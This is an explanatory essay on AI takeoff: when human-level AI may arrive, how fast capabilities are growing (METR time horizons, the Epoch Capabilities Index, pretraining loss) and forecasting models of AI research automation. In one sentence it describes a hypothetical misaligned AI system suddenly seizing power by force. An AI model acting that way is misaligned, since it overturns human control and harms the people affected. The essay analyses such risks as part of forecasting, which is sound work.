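# AI takeoff: when it comes, how fast it goes, how concentrated it is and what it does to economic growth

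## What does "AI takeoff" mean, and what questions does it raise?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it and begins to transform the world. The classic argument that it will come is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to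 control it.

Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. His argument shows that a machine better than people at designing machines could make at least one improvement that people could not. It doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and later improvements might be much harder to find than early ones. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since reproduction is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much could probably reach ultraintelligence. Much of the later argument about speed is over whether the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence is that small.

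In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good guessed that takeoff would come in 1978. He also predicted progress far faster than any science had seen, recommended a single machine under the United Nations to prevent conflict between rival machines, and expected unemployment. By 1965 he had changed his forecast to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but people still disagree about the four questions he addressed in 1962: when takeoff comes, how fast it goes, how concentrated it is and what it does to the economy.

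Researchers now call Good's mechanism recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do nearly all the work and the gains soon taper off. Predicting an intelligence explosion is a much stronger claim. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

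### Four questions and how to measure them

Estimating when AI takeoff will happen requires a defined end point. In *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses a fairly exact one, the year in which AI could readily do virtually all cognitive tasks. He counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, that includes diagnosing the problem with a pipe and deciding from second to second what to do about it, but not turning the wrench. "Readily" means that firms could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He also requires enough computing power to run the AI at scale, so an AI that writes perfect emails would not count as having automated email if the world's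 chips could run only one copy.

With those definitions, takeoff speed can be measured in years. Davidson's main measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes less than three months, assuming that AI reaches 100% by 2100. The chance of a takeoff under three years falls to about 30% if the measure counts only tasks in AI research, instead of tasks across the whole economy. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first, so research is already moving faster by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks.

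Davidson concedes that nobody can read these percentages directly from existing data. Forecasters therefore use substitutes such as benchmark scores or the length of the tasks an AI can finish.

"Fast" and "slow" takeoff have no agreed meaning. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can lead to an economy that doubles in a year, which is fast by everyday standards, so a forecast of "slow takeoff" means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

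Locality is the degree to which AI progress is concentrated in one project, firm or country. It was central to a long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One way to measure it is by how many months the second-best project needs to match the leader, and whether that lag is growing. The same lag leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If ability, on some chosen scale, doubles every 12 months, a rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's level, but if it doubles every month, the same rival has less than 2%. If progress speeds up, a project could therefore pull far ahead in ability even while its rivals stay the same number of months behind.

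For economic growth, a natural test is whether world output ever grows by 30% or more in a year. Barnett suggests roughly that threshold in defining "no takeoff", the view that growth never gets so high. Recent growth of about 3% a year doubles the economy in 23 years, while 30% growth would double it in under three. Davidson also uses a lower bar, measuring the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. When Davidson wrote, world growth had last exceeded 5% in 2006. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for earlier signs in twelve indicators, including productivity, interest rates and the share of income going to owners of capital. It reports no decisive evidence of takeoff so far.

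### What AI can do and what it changes

Davidson separates *capabilities takeoff*, the rise in what AI systems can do, from *impact takeoff*, the rise in their effect on the world. The 20%-to-100% measure concerns capabilities, so an AI that could do a fifth of all paid cognitive work passes the 20% mark even if no firm has bought it. Davidson guessed that capabilities would take about three years to rise from 20% to 100%, and that firms and governments would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, the workers and organisations they threaten resist them, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions.

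The common terms *superintelligence* and *transformative AI* reflect this distinction, the first concerning ability and the second effect. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. To give some idea of the scale, Davidson calculates that world output was growing fast enough to double every 223 years in the period up to 1820, and every 33 years in the period up to 1913. A popular product or even a very profitable industry falls far short of that. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), wrote that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it.

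The four answers can differ. Suppose that within one year AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but regulation, safety worries and a lack of physical equipment keep most of it out of use. Firms then adopt it over several decades, and economic growth rises slowly from 3% to 4%. In this case, the takeoff in capabilities is very fast but has little effect on growth. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and new supply chains for specialised materials take time. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect human-level AI very soon but a transformed world much later.

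Physical limits alone would probably not keep growth that low. In the growth model behind Davidson's report, output rises only about fourfold if cognitive labour increases without limit while technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed, but that equals 47 years of growth at 3% a year. Adoption would also have to be slow for measured growth to stay almost flat.

Hanson's scenario is nearly the reverse, with explosive growth and low locality. He argues that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but doubts that any one project, or even a small group of them, would outstrip the rest of the world. AI's impact can also grow faster than its capabilities. In an extreme case Davidson describes, regulation stops AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with people's, suddenly takes power by force.

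These questions are linked. A faster takeoff leaves less time for advances to spread, which favours a single leader. If the difficulty of building human-level AI stays fixed, a faster takeoff also implies that human-level AI arrives later, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may therefore well be the quicker one in calendar time, since AI starts helping with AI development earlier.

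### The inputs to AI progress

Most forecasts start from *training compute*, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Researchers measure it in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. Training a language model has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This second stage works best when a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests.

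Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the training compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

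The concept makes it possible to calculate takeoff speed from how much more effective compute is needed and how fast it grows. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grows fivefold each year, that takes 5.7 years. If it grows a hundredfold each year, it takes two. Davidson thought growth in this period would probably exceed the lower rate and could reach the higher one. The weak point is the 10,000 figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Ord raises the deeper problem that even unlimited effective compute might not produce an AI that excels at everything, because performance could level off in fields where no computer can check the answers.

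Economists' models also use *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in one input. If 1% more researchers make progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the researchers makes progress only about 41% faster. The *elasticity of substitution* describes how easily one input can replace another. It is low between design work and bricks because extra architects cannot replace bricks, so the scarcer of the two limits how many houses get built. The fourfold limit in Davidson's model arises for the same reason, since past some point more thinking does not make up for missing machines and buildings.

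### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows two quantities that both start at 1 and take 12 months to double for the first time. One then keeps doubling every 12 months, while the other takes 6 months for its next doubling, then 3, then 1.5, and so on.

| Months elapsed | Doubling every 12 months | Each doubling takes half as long |
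|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 23.25 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite, on paper |

The first quantity never reaches infinity, but the second does at 24 months, because its doubling times (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on) add up to 24. The equation for the exponential case is dA/dt = kA, which means the quantity A grows at a rate proportional to its size. The equation for the hyperbolic case is dA/dt = kAᵖ, where p is greater than 1. In the table, p is 2.

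Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows how AI might produce such a pattern. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to make chips faster. When chip speed doubles, the AI researchers also run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so chip speed becomes infinite after four years.

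Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow the formula to the end. In the table's last column, every doubling after the tenth must happen in the final 17 hours, and no chip factory or long training run could keep up. Ability may also have a ceiling, in which case the curve would flatten near it. The formula can still be useful before it breaks down, since a hyperbola that fits for only two years may cover a much larger rise in ability than an exponential that fits for ten.

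Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure will eventually overtake any exponential but will still be finite on every date.

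## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and is the pace rising?

On most broad measures, AI has improved about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. It is less clear whether the pace is still rising, because the measures give different results for 2026 and the best models now pass most of the older tests.

### The time horizon

The research nonprofit METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It collected multi-step software and reasoning tasks, timed people with the right expertise as they did them, and gave the same tasks to AI models. The time people needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR attributes this to AI agents struggling to string many steps together, even though they often have the skill for each one.

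METR then fits a curve to each model's results. The chance P that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, the example is Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025. METR put its horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. That is the time a skilled person would need for the task, which may be very different from the time the model takes.

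METR originally estimated that horizons double about every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and recalculated, finding a doubling time of about four months for models released since 2024 and about three months for those from 2025 alone. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, a seven-month doubling time would give a horizon of 16 hours one year later, while a four-month doubling time would give 39 hours, about a working week.

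The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend itself could also be wrong if METR had more skilled people do the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This possibility remains untested.

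Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's horizon is already far above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain the rapid growth of late 2025.

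By 2026, the bigger problem was that the task suite had become too easy. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few of those were left. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Many other benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an AI explores and solves unfamiliar environments.

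METR's November 20, 2026 update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did much worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

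### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any one test by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI computes it with a method from exam design, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a describes how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a model one unit above it has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. The ECI applies this idea to whole benchmarks. It estimates every ability and difficulty together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

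Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-3.5 scored about 119 in 2022, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached about 159 in March 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in the time horizon also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

A trend can seem to bend by chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well different curves forecast four measures of AI capabilities. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. A single straight line did poorly for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of maths benchmarks. A straight line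 in the logarithm means exponential growth, so the time horizon had grown faster than exponentially.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three measures best. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer arrived in the same few months, so Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects. Several curves that keep steepening also predicted well. The data are therefore compatible with either a single speed-up in 2024 or continuing acceleration, which have very different implications for takeoff.

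The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up would be hard to detect. The exception still matters because the three measures that sped up mostly test maths and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Those three are therefore weak evidence of faster progress at everything.

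METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The size of the speed-up depends on how the trend is fitted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) got a good fit from one large jump, when Anthropic seems to have introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

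This speed-up does not compound with the one in 2024, because they happened at different companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's progress, and that Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, about a year apart. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. Nobody credits OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to AI coding agents, which were still weak, so a similar speed-up at Anthropic is not good evidence on its own that coding agents caused it.

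### Pretraining loss

Benchmark scores reflect all the training a model has had, while pretraining loss measures only the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it a 48% chance would have 0.73.

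In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to use the measure in setting limits on the pace of development. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November has 0.732, a difference larger than a year's progress at the old rate.

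The shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some progress and make the early part of the curve look too flat. This change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

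Anthropic published its own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives losses from the first Claude model to three unreleased ones. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, about 0.02 a year, and then to 0.225 by November, about 0.04 a year. This rough doubling of the rate depends partly on the unreleased models, since the best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached only 0.237. The unreleased models also make the recent slope look steeper because they are dated earlier than they would be if Anthropic had waited to release them.

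The table gives the loss and AECI scores that 机器之心 reported for some of the models. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one, which may favour Claude on AECI.

| Company | Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
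| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
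| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed, because the gains came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable. Loss is therefore a poor measure of a finished model's ability, and loss falling seven times faster does not mean that AI is progressing seven times faster.

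METR finds no break in early 2026 in the ECI or its own METR Capability Index, which is still odd given the sharp break in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this, which the Swedish news site Techkoll summarises in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer, and benchmarks usually don't limit how much they produce. A model can therefore score higher either by predicting text better or by making better use of its output. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of output until 2025 and mostly from prediction in 2026, total ability could have risen steadily even as loss suddenly dropped.

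### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Better pretraining methods would then be an early product of the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. The timing fits, since AI agents had become useful for research by early 2026. EconoTimes reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the separate speed-up in Anthropic's capability scores, but cited no decisive evidence. A loss curve can't show whether AI contributed, because it looks the same whether people or AI found the better methods. Productivity studies inside the companies are more direct evidence.

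In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thinks ordinary human work could account for most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Improvements that would normally have appeared one by one in 2024 and 2025 may therefore have arrived in a single model. The stall would then explain both the flat line before February 2026 and part of the steep line after it.

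OpenAI's use of spare computing power could explain more of the fall. While pretraining was stuck, OpenAI had more hardware available than its pretraining runs used. Once it fixed the problems, it could train several larger models in quick succession without waiting for new chips. gw guesses that five to six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a few overlapping training runs of three to four months each.

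Anthropic's curve gives this account some support. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and the break in its curve is milder than OpenAI's, and METR thinks OpenAI's flatter start may explain part of the difference, according to Techkoll. This would fit a recovery from a stall at OpenAI. But larger training runs probably don't explain Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less, and Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to better algorithms, as 机器之心 reports. It is unclear how much of that algorithmic work AI did.

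gw's account rests partly on guesses about when OpenAI trained which model, but it is the simplest explanation for much of the break. It also makes a prediction. A backlog of research and spare hardware can each be used only once, so OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly. If it keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, the case for AI-assisted research becomes much stronger.

### The falling cost of a given ability

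Better methods can also make AI of a given ability cheaper to run, so the first AI able to do some kind of work may not stay rare for long. If the cost fell tenfold in a year, a company that could afford to run 1,000 copies of a model could then run 10,000 equally capable ones for the same money. Davidson's definition of automation requires enough computing power to run AI at scale, so falling costs shorten the time between the first capable model and automation.

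### Reliability and real work

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, especially where mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. In the example, the model with a one-hour horizon reaches 80% success only on 15-minute tasks and 95% only on tasks of about three minutes. How much the horizon shrinks depends on β, but a model with a long 50% horizon can still have a short horizon for dependable work.

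Benchmark tasks also tend to have clear instructions and a definite test of success, while real work often has neither. METR wrote in 2025 that models at the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, despite their rapidly rising scores. It also said it was unclear how those scores related to real-world impact.

More recent data suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work is still large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Some of the gap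 may come from Naam's method, which converts ECI scores into time horizons instead of using measured ones. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons on real work doubled every four months, they would take about 20 months to reach the level that the benchmarks already imply.

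## When will AI be able to do most human cognitive work?

In 2026, models that extrapolate trends in AI mostly gave dates between 2027 and the early 2030s, while a large panel of experts gave a median of 2050. Forecasters define "most cognitive work" somewhat differently, but that explains only a few years of the gap, and the rest comes from how much each forecaster trusts the trends.

### Compute anchors

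One of the oldest ways to forecast this is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and work out when computers will match it. The history in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg both predicted it for the late 2020s, and neither has changed his forecast since.

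In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a brain, rather than to run one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains her method. Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much training compute a neural network of that capacity would need with 2020 methods. She reduced that number each year to allow for better algorithms, projected chip prices and AI budgets, and looked for the year when a developer could afford the training run. Nobody knew the training requirement, so she averaged several guesses. One was the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and others depended on whether the AI had to plan over seconds or years. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

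Most forecasters now consider that date much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithmic efficiency, which grew by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% Cotra assumed. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but effective compute still grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If AI in 2020 needed a trillion times more effective compute to reach the goal, it would get there in 2042 at the slower rate and in 2032 at the faster one.

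Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mostly from a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that she also used single values where a range would have been more honest, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many forecasters now favour.

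Davidson's 2023 model kept the compute requirement and added AI's help with research, which brought the median to the early 2040s. The same model gives 2030 when measured growth rates replace Davidson's guesses. Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, gives 2034.

The training requirement is still a guess, but fast growth makes errors in it matter less. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, an estimate 1,000 times too low would put the date only about three years too early. A worse problem would be if AI lacked some ability that extra compute doesn't supply, and no calculation based on the brain can rule that out.

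### A small trend model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026 by Thomas Kwa, drops the brain and starts from the work that AI can already do. It has eight parameters and two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

S is algorithmic efficiency and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each person's effort goes twice as far if AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as far if it does 99%. The exponent α limits the benefit, because research also needs compute for experiments. With α at 0.2, a value within Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in labour makes research only 2.5 times faster. The higher β is, the more quickly improvements get harder to find.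 In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises beyond that.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year. The model repeats its calculation, drawing each parameter at random from a range. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary but mid-2032 later in the note. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035.

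The model's weak point is v. At one end of Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times more effective compute, and at the other end it takes about 240 million times more. Almost no data exist to narrow this range, and Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses. Nobody can usefully test the model on the past either, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

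Some of the model's assumptions are deliberately cautious. For instance, AI never automates 100% of the tasks, and it gets no separate advantage from superhuman research judgement. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it down on purpose. In his tests, a later date required both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. The early 2030s estimate is therefore fairly robust within this kind of model, but it could still be wrong if all such models share an error. AI research is also only one kind of cognitive work, and AI companies are trying especially hard to automate it.

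### A detailed simulation

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its AI Futures Model, from December 2025, has 33 parameters and covers both takeoff and the period before it.

The simulation first extends METR's time horizon trend until AI could replace a leading company's whole coding staff, a milestone the group calls the *Automated Coder*. Slower growth in compute and hiring can slow the trend, and AI's help with research can speed it up. The group also expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must steepen at some point.

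After that, progress depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers obsolete. How long the stage takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when it masters coding, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the work.

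In the last stage, AI improves itself without people. The milestone closest to "most cognitive work" is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, when AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The group translates research ability into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for coding are more reliable than its other dates.

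The December version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder under the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder comes after 2085. The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

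The fastest takeoffs happen when better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, which happened in 38% of the runs. With median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, so a fast takeoff also needs growing compute.

In the simulation, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Feedback is stronger than *AI 2027* assumed in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs where coding is automated in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, because a later takeoff would start with far more computing power already in place.

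#### How the dates have moved

The December version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. The shift came mostly from fixing the model rather than from developments in AI. In the five-year comparison, about two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with research before coding was fully automated. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and it had overstated how much half-capable systems would help, partly because of a bug. New parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year.

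Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group gives the most weight, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If uplift was only 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029, so a large error in the starting value moves the date by only a year, provided that the doubling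 continues.

The doublings speed up in the full simulation, so the date is earlier. According to readers of the AI Futures Project update, its forecast page gave October 2027 for the Automated Coder under the uplift method, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. They also quoted Kokotajlo's median of November 2028 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

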